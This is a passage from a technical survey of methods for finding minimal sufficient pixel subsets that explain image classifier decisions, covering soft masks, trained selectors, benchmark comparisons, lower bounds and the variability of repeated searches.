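A mask can also take any value between 0 and 1 at each pixel, where 0.4 means 40% of the original pixel and 60% of the masking value. The classifier's output then changes smoothly with the mask, and one backward pass shows how to adjust all the pixels at once. A typical objective is

$$\min_{m \in [0,1]^n}\; \left|f(x) - f(x_m)\right| + \lambda_1 \sum_i m_i + \lambda_2\,\mathrm{TV}(m).$$

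The first term keeps the score close to the original and the second penalises visible area. The third, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it favours solid patches over specks. These methods are grey-box because they need the network's gradients.

A soft mask can satisfy this objective without selecting any pixels. For example, a mask of 0.3 everywhere darkens a photograph but hides none of it. The classifier may still recognise the picture, and the area term counts only 30% of the image, but a threshold of 0.5 then removes every pixel. Thresholding produces a different input from the one the method optimised, so checking whether the remaining pixels are sufficient takes another model call.

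*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations* reduces this problem by treating $m_i$ as the probability that pixel $i$ is visible. At each of 1,000 steps, it draws ten masks in which every pixel is either shown or replaced by its mean value over the training images, and averages their scores. A smooth approximation called Gumbel-Softmax lets the gradient pass through the random draws. Finding one sufficient mask therefore takes 10,000 masked images, each with a backward pass.

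On scans with several brain haemorrhages, the sufficient masks covered one or two haemorrhages but never all of them. Masks optimised for necessity covered at least part of every haemorrhage. The average scan scored about 0.64 for haemorrhage. If the cut-off for a positive result is 0.5, an empty set of pixels, which leaves only the average scan, already keeps the label, and only the requirement to stay close to the original score prevents an empty explanation.

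### A learnable budget

SEAMS, the method in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, lets the optimiser choose how much of the image to keep. Each pixel has a positive activation $u_i$, and the mask is

$$m_i = \min\left(1,\; \alpha\,\frac{u_i}{\bar u}\right),$$

where $\bar u$ is the average activation and $\alpha$ is the budget. Suppose the image has 100 pixels and $\alpha$ is 0.1. If ten pixels share all the activation equally, each gets a mask value of exactly 1. Raising one pixel's activation lowers the others' share, and this competition drives most values towards 0 or 1.

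The loss is the squared change in the chosen output plus $2\alpha$. The output can be a class probability or an internal representation. SEAMS computes the change on randomly cropped, rotated and recoloured copies of the masked image, so that the mask doesn't depend on exact pixel positions. In an image of a sundae, which the network scored 0.47 for "ice cream" and 0.44 for "chocolate sauce", separate runs for the two classes picked out the white scoop and the brown drizzle, each with a budget of about 1.5% of the image.

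The factor of 2 limits how much of the image a mask can keep before losing the prediction becomes the better solution. If the class probability is $p$, losing the prediction completely adds at most $p^2$ to the objective, while keeping a fraction $\alpha$ of the image adds $2\alpha$. A mask is therefore worth keeping only if $\alpha$ is below $p^2/2$. For the ladybug, with a confidence of 0.46, the limit is about 11% of the image. At a confidence of 0.2 it is 2%. If the smallest sufficient subset is larger than the limit, the best solution does not preserve the label. The budgets for class probabilities averaged between 1% and 2% on ten test images, so the limit probably matters only when the classifier is unsure.

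SEAMS fills the hidden area with a mixture of a heavily blurred copy of the image and a distorted one. Its masks can be much less sufficient with another filling. The table gives the probability of the original class when either plain grey or blur replaces the hidden pixels:

| Image | Grey | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Average of ten | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| Spaniel | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Coucal (a bird) | 0.26 | 1.00 |
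| Carousel | 0.97 | 0.97 |

*What Pixels Are Enough?* interprets the gap as a measure of how much the masks rely on the blurred context, not as a failure of the optimisation. This is fair, but it means that the explanation of the coucal consists of the selected pixels plus a blurred picture of the whole scene. The comparison doesn't include the score of the blurred picture alone, which would show how much the selected pixels contribute.

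SEAMS takes about 40 seconds per image with 2,000 steps. Fewer steps can rank the pixels better. When only the top 10% of pixels stayed visible, the class probability was 80% with 50 steps and 73% with 500. The longer run produces a sparser mask, which leaves most of the image unranked.

### Where the gradient gets stuck

A gradient shows only which small changes would improve the current mask. Suppose an image contains two objects of the same class, covering 5% and 2% of the image, and showing either one gives the full score. With SEAMS's area weight of 2, the area penalty is 0.10 for a mask on the larger object and 0.04 for a mask on the smaller one. If the optimiser has settled on the larger object, adding parts of the smaller one raises the penalty, up to 0.14 when both are shown, without improving the score. Every small step towards the better mask therefore increases the loss at first,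 and the optimiser stays where it is.

The mask's starting values and the random draws can determine which object the mask selects. A reasonable remedy is to run the optimiser from several starts and keep the smallest subset that passes the test. Averaging the runs is riskier. For its main benchmark, *What Pixels Are Enough?* takes the median of three masks at every pixel, and if each run settles on a different strawberry, the median is zero everywhere.

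Relaxation thus replaces a search over subsets with a smooth problem that has many local optima. It does not guarantee a sufficient result, although a test after thresholding can check for sufficiency. It also does not guarantee minimality, or even 1-minimality, because extra pixels that smooth an edge reduce the total variation penalty. If the thresholded subset is sufficient, the trimming passes from the earlier section can make it 1-minimal.

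### Networks that choose their own pixels

Optimising a new mask for every image repeats work if the images are alike. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations* avoids this for photographs of faces by training a second network to produce masks for a fixed smile classifier. The sufficient masks show only the smile, while the necessary ones add the dimples and eyes. Once trained, the second network produces each mask in a single pass, but the mask for any particular face can be wrong.

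Bassan, Eliav and Gur go further and train the classifier to explain itself. Their method, sufficient subset training, gives the network a second output with a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel. Pixels at 0.5 or above form the subset $S$. During training, the network first classifies the whole image, then classifies it again with the pixels outside $S$ replaced. The loss has three parts:

$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda L_{\text{faith}} + \xi L_{\text{card}}.$$

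$L_{\text{pred}}$ penalises wrong labels, $L_{\text{faith}}$ penalises a different label on the second pass, and $L_{\text{card}}$, the sum of the pixel outputs, keeps the subset small. The image experiments set $\lambda$ to 1 and tune only $\xi$.

The results depend heavily on what replaces the other pixels. In the table, "small changes" means an attack algorithm alters each of those pixels by up to 0.12 to try to change the label.

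| Images | Other pixels | Subset size | Subsets that pass | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | small changes | 1.4% | 99.3% | +0.15 |
| Handwritten digits | random values | 0.65% | 99.1% | +0.36 |
| Handwritten digits | zero | 23.7% | 96.5% | −1.26 |
| CIFAR-10 | small changes | 13.0% | 90.4% | −1.96 |
| ImageNet | small changes | 0.46% | 80.9% | −4.7 |

Producing a subset takes about a ten-thousandth of a second for an ImageNet image and less for the smaller images, while the search methods in the same comparison take two minutes or more per ImageNet image. Training takes about twice as much computation as usual, and more when it includes attacks.

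The "small changes" rows are a weak test of their tiny subsets, because the rest of the picture stays almost fully visible. Anchors, which draws random fillings, produced subsets for the same digits that passed this test 97.5% of the time but passed only 16.1% of the time when the other pixels were set to zero. Only the row with zeros matches the plain-mask test, and its subsets cover nearly a quarter of the image. Surviving the attack also doesn't prove that a subset is robust, since a stronger attack might still change the label.

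In the row with random values, the subsets average about five of 784 pixels, which is very little to recognise a digit from. The same network chooses the pixels and then classifies the digit from them, so it could learn a code in which certain positions stand for certain digits. Jethani and colleagues warned in 2021 that trained explainers can encode predictions in this way. In the overinterpretation study, the positions of the pixels also appeared to reveal the label, even though nobody had trained the network to choose them. If a second network, trained separately on randomly masked digits, can't classify the digits from these subsets, the pixels probably work as a code.

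The classifier also adapts to whatever subset it gets. When $\xi$ is close to zero, the subsets stay at about half of the image. Bassan, Eliav and Gur think this half is an arbitrary result of the random starting weights and is probably enough for the label anyway.

Training a network to select pixels approximates the search itself, because the network learns to predict the answer that a search would find. The method guarantees nothing about an individual image, not even that the selected pixels are sufficient. On ImageNet, about one in five subsets failed the sufficiency test. If the masking value is fixed, one extra model call detects such failures, and the user can then run a search instead. Like retraining on masked images, the method can't explain a decision that an existing classifier has already made.

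## Comparing the methods by subset size and number of model calls

Two benchmarks from 2026 test several of these methods on the same images. Chockler and colleagues measured the size of the subset obtained from each tool's ranking, while Gu and colleagues counted the model calls used to produce each ranking. Each team developed one of the methods it tested (ReX and PhaseWin, respectively). RISE is the only black-box method in both benchmarks.

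### Subset size on three networks

Chockler and colleagues compared ReX with eight other tools on four collections of photographs, running every tool with its default settings. They then applied the same extraction step to each tool's pixel ranking, restoring pixels in ranked order until the model gives the original label again. The table gives averages for ImageNet. ViT is a vision transformer, ConvNeXt is a convolutional network, and the two AUC columns are for ResNet50.

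| Tool | Subset size, ResNet50 | Subset size, ViT | Subset size, ConvNeXt | Insertion AUC | Deletion AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 16.9% | 2.9% | 1.110 | 0.340 |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 62.8% | 3.4% | 1.006 | 0.407 |
| LIME | 6.5% | 22.5% | 4.9% | 0.987 | 0.331 |
| RISE | 10.3% | 33.6% | 6.2% | 0.890 | 0.373 |
| KernelSHAP | 66.9% | 54.8% | 43.6% | 0.255 | 0.265 |

ReX led to the smallest subsets on all three networks, but on the two convolutional ones they were only modestly smaller than Grad-CAM's. The difference may be even smaller for a typical image. Grad-CAM's subset sizes on ResNet50 had a mean of 4.9% and a standard deviation of 8.4 points, so a minority of images with very large subsets must have raised the average.

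On the transformer, Grad-CAM needed well over half the image. Kelly and Chockler found the same pattern, with subsets averaging 5% of the image on ResNet50 and 61% on Swin-T, another transformer. DD-CAM's developers also got poor results from Grad-CAM on transformers. These results are a good reason to avoid Grad-CAM on transformers, even though all three comparisons come from people with a rival method.

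Using the same extraction step for every tool makes the sizes comparable, but it favours ReX, which was built around that step. LIME, for example, gives all the pixels in a superpixel the same score, so extraction restores them in an arbitrary order. The benchmark also didn't trim any of the subsets, so it compares how well the tools rank pixels. A tool with a worse ranking might produce subsets just as small after trimming.

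The 66.9% for KernelSHAP probably reflects how the benchmark ran it. A random ranking gets the same insertion and deletion AUC on average, because both curves then measure the classifier's confidence on random pixel sets of every size. KernelSHAP's two scores differ by at most 0.01 in all twelve combinations of network and dataset, so its rankings were little better than chance. Chockler and colleagues suggest the method may not suit images, but the default settings may have given it too few masks for the number of units. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* plots a random ordering next to its curves, and doing the same in this benchmark would have made the problem obvious.

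Chockler and colleagues report computing time instead of model calls. On their GPU, ReX and LIME took about four seconds to rank an image's pixels, RISE took ten, and Grad-CAM was almost instantaneous. Extraction brought the total to about six seconds for ReX and four for Grad-CAM. These times depend on the network. For example, Kelly and Chockler's ReX-based method took six seconds per image on ResNet50 and 16 on Swin-T.

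The average Grad-CAM subset on ResNet50 has about 2,400 pixels. One trimming pass over it would take 2.4 seconds at 1,000 calls a second, so Grad-CAM with trimming would take about as long as ReX without trimming. We can't tell from the benchmark which of the two would produce the smaller subset.

### Ranking quality and model calls

Gu and colleagues used 5,000 ImageNet photographs that CLIP ViT-L/14, a transformer trained on images and their captions, had classified correctly. They ran a segmentation algorithm on each photograph with a target of 50 superpixels, then ranked the superpixels with each method. HSIC, like RISE, uses random masks, but it measures the statistical dependence between the masks and the classifier's output. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients as a blank image gradually changes into the photograph.

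| Method | Model calls | Insertion AUC | Deletion AUC | μ-fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 1,736 | 0.824 | 0.139 | 0.174 |
| PhaseWin | 872 | 0.799 | 0.163 | 0.172 |
| HSIC | 1,536 | 0.676 | 0.262 | 0.160 |
| RISE | 5,000 | 0.636 | 0.316 | 0.151 |
| Integrated Gradients | not reported | 0.421 | 0.501 | 0.189 |

PhaseWin kept 97% of greedy search's insertion AUC with half the model calls. On Grounding DINO, an object detector, it kept 92% with about a fifth of the calls. However, 54% of greedy search's total advantage came from the 13% of classification tests in which PhaseWin trailed by more than ten points.

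These call counts are for complete rankings, which an insertion curve requires. A complete two-sided ranking of $n$ regions takes $n(n+1)$ calls, so 1,736 calls correspond to about 41 regions, fewer than the 50 requested. Someone who wants only a sufficient subset can stop as soon as the model predicts the original label again. If five of 50 regions are enough, greedy search with the two-sided score takes 480 calls. PhaseWin can stop early too, but the benchmark doesn't measure how many fewer calls it would then need than greedy search.

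The high scores of greedy search are partly built in. Let $P_k$ be the top $k$ regions of a ranking, and suppose all regions have the same area. Averaging the two-sided score over the whole ranking gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} F(P_k) = \text{insertion AUC} - \text{deletion AUC} + G(U).$$

The last term is the confidence on the full image, which is the same for every ranking. At each step, greedy search picks the region that makes the next term of this sum as large as possible, so it directly targets the two metrics later used to evaluate it. RISE and HSIC don't target these metrics, and the benchmark also has to average their pixel maps over superpixels. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that direct region ordering is highly aligned with the insertion and deletion protocol.

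The benchmark therefore supports PhaseWin as a substitute for greedy search that needs fewer model calls, since both optimize the same objective. It is weaker evidence that either one explains the classifier better than RISE does. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains a network on smoothed versions of the insertion and deletion metrics, so its high scores on those metrics would be even less informative.

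### Why the curves are poor measures of a subset

Suppose the classifier's confidence is either 0 or 1 and the sufficiency test is monotone. If the label returns once a fraction $s$ of the image is visible, insertion AUC is about $1-s$. If the label disappears once a fraction $d$ has been removed, deletion AUC is about $d$. Insertion AUC then measures how soon the top-ranked pixels include a sufficient subset, and deletion AUC measures how soon they include a necessary one.

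The model's confidence keeps changing after enough pixels have been inserted to restore the label, and most of the insertion curve lies beyond that point. On ResNet50, the average subsets for ReX and Grad-CAM differ by 1.5% of the image, which would change insertion AUC by 0.015 if confidence jumped from 0 to 1 when the label returned. The actual difference was 0.104, so most of it came from the rest of the pixel ranking. On the ViT, LIME had a higher insertion AUC than ReX on all four datasets, even though ReX's subsets were smaller.

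Deletion AUC is harder to defend as a measure of sufficient subsets because, as the starfish photograph showed, it penalises rankings that reveal several explanations. Chockler and colleagues contrast that photograph with one of a bison, whose map has a single peak and a deletion AUC of only 0.10. They argue that a map with several explanations can score low only by hiding all but one. This is slightly too strong, because a map could also score low by ranking the most fragile part of each explanation first, though it would then be of little use for finding a sufficient subset.

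KernelSHAP's results are further evidence against using deletion AUC to compare methods. On ResNet50, its nearly random pixel rankings scored better on deletion than ReX, Grad-CAM, LIME and RISE, even though it needed two thirds of the image to restore the label. This is probably because deleting scattered pixels damages every part of an object at once, while deleting one compact patch leaves the rest intact.

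Other metrics can reverse the order. In Gu and colleagues' results, Integrated Gradients came last of the eight methods on insertion and deletion but first on μ-fidelity (the last column), which measures how well the scores of randomly chosen regions predict the drop in confidence when those regions are masked. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* proves that such reversals can occur between three common criteria, two of which are the drop in score when only the subset is visible and the drop when only the subset is hidden. In the four-region toy image, region A scores best on the first of these because showing it alone keeps the label, while C and D together score best on the second because hiding them changes the label.

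Subset size avoids these problems, but the comparison is fair only if every method must reach the same confidence. Chockler and colleagues required only that a subset keep the same top label, so some of the smallest subsets in their benchmark may be very weak evidence for that label.

### Measuring the distance from the minimum

Neither benchmark shows how much larger than the minimum these subsets are. Anyone with access to the classifier can estimate this in three ways.

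The most direct comparison is with the exhaustive check over 16 regions described earlier, which takes at most 6,885 calls per image if five or fewer regions are enough. If a method ranks pixels, we can average its scores over each region and restore the regions in order of average score. If a method finds the smallest sufficient set of regions in all of 300 randomly chosen images, we can be 95% confident that it misses it in fewer than about 1% of similar images when they are divided into 16 regions.

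Another way is to plant evidence in a known location. For example, one could train a copy of the classifier on photographs in which a 10×10-pixel stamp always determines the label. If the copy still gives the same label when it sees only the stamp, the minimum is at most 100 pixels, and a method that returns 2,000 pixels returns at least 20 times the minimum. This result applies to the retrained copy, and the original classifier may behave differently.

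*The Query Channel* (2026) marks the face in a photograph of an astronaut as the true explanation, without retraining any model. It then queries an oracle with masked versions of the image and fits a linear formula to the answers, much as LIME does. It keeps the number of queries fixed and varies the number of superpixels. With few superpixels, the formula recovers the face clearly. In general, 500 queries can't determine the 1,000 unknown weights of a linear formula, so dividing the image more finely only helps if the number of queries grows too.

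Another test is to add irrelevant pixels to an image and see how many of them a method selects. Chockler and colleagues pasted patches onto ImageNet photographs without changing ResNet50's labels. KernelSHAP ranked pixels almost at random, and 8% of the pixels it selected were inside the patch, which is probably the patch's share of the image. The figure was 3% for ReX and 15% for Grad-CAM. This test can show that a subset includes unnecessary pixels, but not how small the smallest sufficient subset is.

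The third approach is to prove a lower bound on the size of the smallest sufficient subset. It uses Kelly and Chockler's result that, under a monotone test, every sufficient subset overlaps every necessary one. If the two didn't overlap, masking the necessary subset would leave the sufficient one fully visible, and the label would have to both change and stay the same. If no two of $m$ necessary subsets overlap, a sufficient subset must contain a different region from each, so it has at least $m$ regions.

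A simple procedure finds such subsets:

1. Show only the regions in the necessary subsets found so far, which at the start means a blank image. Stop if the label returns.
2. Otherwise, restore the masked regions one at a time, masking a region again if it brings the label back.
3. The regions that are still masked at the end form a new necessary subset. Go back to step 1.

In the image with two bicycles, A and B are the wheels of one bicycle, C and D are the wheels of the other, and E is the road. Restoring the regions in the order E, A, B, C, D leaves B and D masked, so neither bicycle has both wheels visible. The next round leaves A and C masked. The label returns when all four wheels are visible, so the procedure stops after 11 calls with a lower bound of two regions. If a search returned A and B, that subset would therefore be of minimum size.

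The bound can be wrong if the test isn't monotone. In the four-region toy image, masking A and B changes the label, and so does masking C and D. These necessary subsets don't overlap, so the bound is two, but A alone is sufficient. Kelly and Chockler prove that the overlap property holds for any classifier if a sufficient subset has to keep the label under every partial masking of the other regions. Under this stricter test, the smallest sufficient subsets in the toy image are AD and BD, which match the bound of two.

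The bound can also be correct but far too low. If any five of 50 regions keep the label but no four do, a necessary subset has at least 46 regions. Only one subset that large fits in the image without overlap, so the bound is one, while the true minimum is five.

Using overlapping necessary subsets closes this gap. This approach rests on a result described in *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023). When the test requires the label to stay the same under every filling, the smallest set that shares an element with every contrastive example is a minimum explanation. Finding that set is NP-hard, although modern solvers can often do it. Listing the contrastive examples can also be a problem. In the example where any five of 50 regions are enough, there are 230,300 necessary subsets of 46 regions alone.

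*Towards Formal XAI* (Bassan and Katz, 2022) avoids the long list by using only single pixels and pairs. A verifier first looks for single pixels that can change the label. Every explanation must include all of these. The verifier then looks for pairs of the remaining pixels that can change the label together. The lower bound on explanation size is the number of such single pixels plus the size of the smallest set that includes at least one pixel from every pair. Meanwhile, a second search removes pixels from the full image to find a subset-minimal explanation. If that explanation has seven pixels and the lower bound is five, it is at most 1.4 times the minimum size.

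Bassan and Katz tested their method on networks that classify digits and clothing. It requires the network's weights, but the same idea works with a plain mask and no weights, provided the test is monotone. With 50 regions, checking every region and every pair takes 1,275 model calls.

### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends first on how much access the user has to the classifier. ReX, delta debugging and one-at-a-time removal work even if the classifier returns only its top label. Greedy search, PhaseWin, LIME and RISE work best with confidence scores. Grad-CAM, soft masks and Batched Gradient SIS need gradients, and DD-CAM needs the network's internal layers.

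When scores are available, greedy search is a sensible choice for about 50 regions, and ReX for single pixels. The benchmarks above don't compare these two methods, so they don't show which gives smaller subsets. PhaseWin is worth considering when each model call takes a lot of compute and a complete ranking is needed. Chen and colleagues report that LiMA is also faster than plain greedy search, running at 1.6 times its speed. They no longer assume that their score is submodular.

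After a final check and trimming, any of these methods yields a subset that is sufficient and 1-minimal. A black-box search normally can't guarantee more than this for photographs at the pixel level. Proving that a subset is minimum requires either an exhaustive search over a few coarse regions or a lower bound that happens to match the subset's size.

A guarantee about many images at once takes fewer model calls. *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (2025) starts from any saliency map and finds, for each image in a calibration set, the highest cut-off at which the selected pixels still keep the label. It then chooses a cut-off low enough for a required share of these images, such as 90%, and applies it to new ones. The guarantee holds on average for images like those in the calibration set. For a single image, running the model once on the selected pixels is more informative,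 because it shows whether they keep that image's label.

| Access and need | Reasonable choice | Model calls per image | What the result guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top label only, about 50 regions | Repeated removal of single regions | at most 1,275 | Sufficient and 1-minimal |
| Top label only, pixels | ReX, then trimming | several thousand | Sufficient and 1-minimal |
| Confidence scores, about 50 regions | Greedy search until the label returns, then trimming | a few hundred if few regions are enough | Sufficient and 1-minimal |
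| Confidence scores, complete ranking | PhaseWin | about 900 in the ImageNet test | None until the label test is run on a chosen cut-off |
| Gradients of a convolutional network, pixels | Grad-CAM, extraction and trimming | several thousand | Sufficient and 1-minimal |
| Proven minimum | Exhaustive search over 16 regions | at most 65,536 | Minimum for those regions |
| Label must survive every allowed change | Verifier, with the weights of a small network | verifier queries instead | Robust, and subset-minimal if every query finishes |
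| Thousands of similar images | Trained selector or conformal cut-off, plus a check | one or two | Sufficient if the check succeeds |

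## How much the answer changes when the search is repeated

A second run of the same tool on the same photograph may return a different subset, even when the first passes the sufficiency test and has been trimmed. One possible cause is that the random masks or cuts used in the search lead to a worse subset on one run than on another. The other is that the image has several correct answers and each run finds one of them. In the photograph with two bicycles, either pair of wheels is enough for the label, so two runs that return different pairs are both correct.

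Using more masks or partitions reduces noise, but an image with two bicycles can still have more than one correct explanation. Someone who mistakes these explanations for noise may distrust a good tool, or average them into a subset of pixels that fails to explain the classification.

Repeated searches can give different answers because the search is random and because an image can have several sufficient subsets, which are sets of pixels that are each enough to produce the classification. These two causes are easy to confuse because randomness also leads the search to the other correct answers. Grad-CAM uses no random numbers, so it returns the same map every time, even for an image with many sufficient subsets. Fixing the random seed makes any other tool equally repeatable but doesn't improve its answer.

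### How many correct answers an image can have

No subset-minimal set contains another, because the larger one would then not be minimal. This limits how many there can be. In the MultEX paper, Chockler and colleagues apply a theorem of Sperner's, which gives an upper bound for an image of $n$ units:

$$\binom{n}{\lfloor n/2 \rfloor}.$$

An image divided into $n$ units can have at most $\binom{n}{\lfloor n/2 \rfloor}$ subset-minimal sets. To prove this, suppose we reveal the units one at a time in random order. Each visible set contains all the earlier ones, so at most one of them can be subset-minimal. A particular set of $k$ units appears only if its units come first, which has probability $1/\binom{n}{k}$. The sum of these probabilities over all the subset-minimal sets is therefore at most 1. Each probability is at least $1/\binom{n}{\lfloor n/2 \rfloor}$, which gives the bound.

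The bound is about $1.3 \times 10^{14}$ for 50 regions and six for the four-region toy image. The toy image has two such sets, A and BD.

Chockler and colleagues show that the bound is attainable. Their classifier returns the label if at least half of the pixels are green, and their image is entirely green. Every set containing exactly half of the pixels is sufficient, and no smaller set is. Two runs of a randomised search would almost certainly return different sets of this minimum size, with about half of their pixels in common. However, at most two of these sets fit in the image without overlapping, so the number of explanations depends heavily on how much overlap one allows.

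The bound doesn't cover 1-minimal sets, because one such set can contain another, as ABC contains A in the toy image. If a classifier returned the label only for non-empty sets with an even number of regions, every one of those sets would be 1-minimal, and with 50 regions there would be about $5.6 \times 10^{14}$ of them.

A photograph probably has far fewer explanations than this at the level of objects, but it may have a great many at the level of pixels. Replacing one pixel of fur in a sufficient subset with its neighbour will often produce another sufficient subset, which a person would call the same explanation.

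Knowing one explanation doesn't make it easier to check another. Chockler and colleagues' proof treats the full image as the known explanation, although it usually isn't one. A sounder argument adds one extra pixel to any classifier's input and makes that pixel enough for the label by itself. The pixel is then a known explanation, but it doesn't help decide whether a set of the original pixels is subset-minimal.

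One model call can still prove that a second explanation exists. The model classifies the image with the first explanation masked and everything else visible. If the label stays the same, the visible pixels are sufficient. Provided that the blank image has a different label, they therefore contain a subset-minimal set that shares no pixel with the first. In the toy image, masking A leaves BCD, which keeps the label and contains the explanation BD. If the label changes and the test is monotone, every other explanation overlaps the first.

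### Tools that look for several explanations

Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, introduced the structured attention graphs (SAG) mentioned earlier. Their search starts from the patches that rank highest on an existing saliency map. In the widest version, each round tries adding each of 15 high-ranked patches to each of 15 candidate sets, then keeps the 15 extended sets that give the model the highest confidence. A set is finished when the model's confidence reaches 90% of its confidence on the full image. Finding a ten-patch explanation takes nine rounds, or about 2,000 model calls.

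A graph shows how the classifier's confidence falls as patches are removed from each explanation. In one study, 100 participants predicted which of two partly covered images would score higher. Those who saw these graphs did better than those who saw ordinary saliency maps.

Shitole and colleagues ran the search on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images with a VGG network. They report an average of about two explanations per image if explanations can't share patches, and about five if two explanations may share one patch. The first average doesn't match the paper's own breakdown, in which 79% of images have one explanation, 15% have two and 3% have three or four. These percentages imply an average of about 1.2. Chockler and colleagues later ran SAG on VGG19 with the same threshold and found an average of 1.25. The breakdown is therefore more believable than the reported average, and most images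 had only one explanation on this grid.

MultEX searches ReX's pixel ranking instead of a grid. It places a circular window at a random position and shows the classifier only the pixels inside. If the classifier doesn't give the original label, MultEX enlarges the circle a few times, then moves it towards higher-ranked pixels. Once the label returns, MultEX masks the whole image again and restores pixels within the circle in ranked order until the classifier gives that label again. After repeating this from several positions, it keeps the largest number of subsets whose overlap stays below a chosen limit.

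The table shows the average number of non-overlapping explanations per image for about 3,900 ImageNet images and, in brackets, the share of images that had more than one. The averages come from Chockler and colleagues' counts, with "eight or more" treated as eight.

| Network | MultEX, top label only | MultEX, top label and 90% of confidence | SAG, 90% of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 3.4 (92%) | 1.7 (48%) | 1.5 (30%) |
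| ConvNeXt | 4.3 (98%) | 1.2 (13%) | 1.4 (28%) |
| ViT | 1.5 (31%) | 1.1 (5%) | 1.1 (10%) |

Chockler and colleagues write that MultEX consistently finds more explanations than SAG. At the 90% threshold, it does so on ResNet50 but not on the other two networks. SAG doesn't require its subsets to get the right label as the top one, but this hardly explains SAG's lead on ConvNeXt, where about 99% of its subsets got the right label anyway.

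The threshold affects the number of explanations found per image more than the choice of tool does. On ConvNeXt, requiring 90% of the original confidence reduces MultEX's average from 4.3 to 1.2. It therefore makes little sense to report this number without stating the test used.

MultEX's counts are lower bounds on the number of subset-minimal explanations, because each subset it finds passes the test, and so contains at least one such explanation, and the subsets don't overlap. MultEX may miss explanations whose parts lie far apart, because one circle has to cover all the parts. Chockler and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, although their tool did find a two-part explanation for a partly hidden bus.

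Some datasets may have only one explanation per image. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, used ReX on brain scans and photographs of skin lesions. They state in passing, without counts, that multiple explanations do not occur in their data. This is plausible where each image shows a single lesion, but it can't be assumed for scans in general. In the scans with several haemorrhages described earlier, masks containing only one or two of the haemorrhages were sufficient.

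### Measuring the overlap between two runs

The Dice coefficient from the brain scans, $D = 2\,|S \cap T|/(|S| + |T|)$, can also compare the subsets $S$ and $T$ from two runs. It is 1 for identical subsets and 0 for subsets with nothing in common. Intersection over union ($J$), the overlap score from the chest X-rays, ranks pairs of subsets in the same order because $D = 2J/(1+J)$.

A Dice coefficient means little without the value expected by chance. Suppose two random subsets cover fractions $p$ and $q$ of an image with $n$ pixels. Each of the $pn$ pixels in the first subset is also in the second with probability $q$, so the subsets share $pqn$ pixels on average. The expected coefficient is therefore

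$$\frac{2pqn}{pn + qn} = \frac{2pq}{p+q}.$$

If two random subsets each cover a fraction $p$ of the image, their expected coefficient is $p$. For subsets that each cover 4% of the image, the expected coefficient is 0.04, so an observed 0.5 is strong agreement. The 1-complete subsets described earlier cover about 53% of the image, so for subsets of that size 0.5 is slightly worse than chance.

This baseline is too low if both runs find the object and then choose pixels within it at random. If the object covers a fraction $r$ of the image, the expected value rises to $2pq/(r(p+q))$. For two 4% subsets within an object that covers a fifth of the image, it is 0.2. Another useful baseline is the overlap between subsets from different photographs, which accounts for photographers tending to put objects near the centre.

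A difference in size between two subsets also limits their Dice coefficient. Even if the 20-pixel ladybird subset from ReX's home page lay entirely within the tutorial's 140-pixel subset, the coefficient would be only 0.25. It therefore helps to also report how much of the smaller subset lies inside the larger one.

Dice also ignores distance. Two subsets that miss each other by one pixel score 0, just like two subsets in opposite corners. The Hausdorff distance measures how far apart they are:

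$$H(S,T) = \max\left\{\max_{s \in S}\min_{t \in T} d(s,t),\; \max_{t \in T}\min_{s \in S} d(s,t)\right\}.$$

The Hausdorff distance between two subsets is the largest distance from any pixel in either subset to the nearest pixel in the other. If one subset is the black squares of a chessboard with one-pixel squares and the other is the white squares, their Dice coefficient is 0 but their Hausdorff distance is only 1. A single stray pixel can also determine the Hausdorff distance. Two identical 400-pixel patches have a distance of 0, but adding one pixel to the second patch, 150 pixels away from the first, raises the distance to 150, while the Dice coefficient only falls from 1 to 0.999. Reporting both measures avoids mistaking neighboring subsets for unrelated ones, or nearly identical subsets for distant ones.

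### LIME superpixels that change sign

LIME estimates its weights from a random sample of masks, so even the sign of a weight can be wrong. If a superpixel's true weight is 0.01 and the standard error is also 0.01, about one run in six gives it the wrong sign.

In *SLICE* (Bora, Terhörst and colleagues, 2024), some of the five most positive superpixels in one run on a photograph of a cat were negative in another. This is a serious error for a search that restores superpixels in ranked order, because a superpixel near the top of the ranking in one run may be near the bottom in the next.

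They measure the problem with the entropy of the sign. If a superpixel is positive in a share $p$ of the runs, its sign entropy is

$$-p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

This is 0 if the sign never changes, 0.81 if it is positive in 15 of 20 runs, and 1 if it is positive in half of them.

SLICE, a modified version of LIME, refits the linear formula to 10,000 random resamples of the masked images and stops perturbing any superpixel whose weight could be positive or negative. It then repeats this with the remaining superpixels. SLICE also blurs superpixels instead of blacking them out, and chooses the blur width at which the linear formula fits best.

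Bora and colleagues ran each method 20 times on 50 images from each of two datasets, using Inception v3 and ResNet50. SLICE was significantly more consistent than LIME and than BayLIME, a variant that combines LIME's samples with prior information. SLICE found at least one superpixel with a stable sign in all but one of the 200 combinations of image and network. Blurring alone improved consistency more than removing superpixels alone, and combining them improved it most.

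The consistency score multiplies the average stability of the signs by the average similarity of the rankings. The similarity measure puts about 80% of its weight on whether the same superpixel comes first. Two runs can therefore score well even if their rankings differ from the second superpixel on, which matters if restoring the label takes five superpixels.

The blur is also very weak. It mixes each pixel only with those up to two rows or columns away, so most photographs remain easy to recognise. The classifier's score then changes little from mask to mask, and a linear formula fits small changes well. This makes the weights more stable, but they describe how the classifier responds to slight blurring, not how it would respond if the superpixels were hidden. A subset built from SLICE's ranking therefore still needs the usual test against a real masking value.

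### Repeated runs of soft masks and ReX

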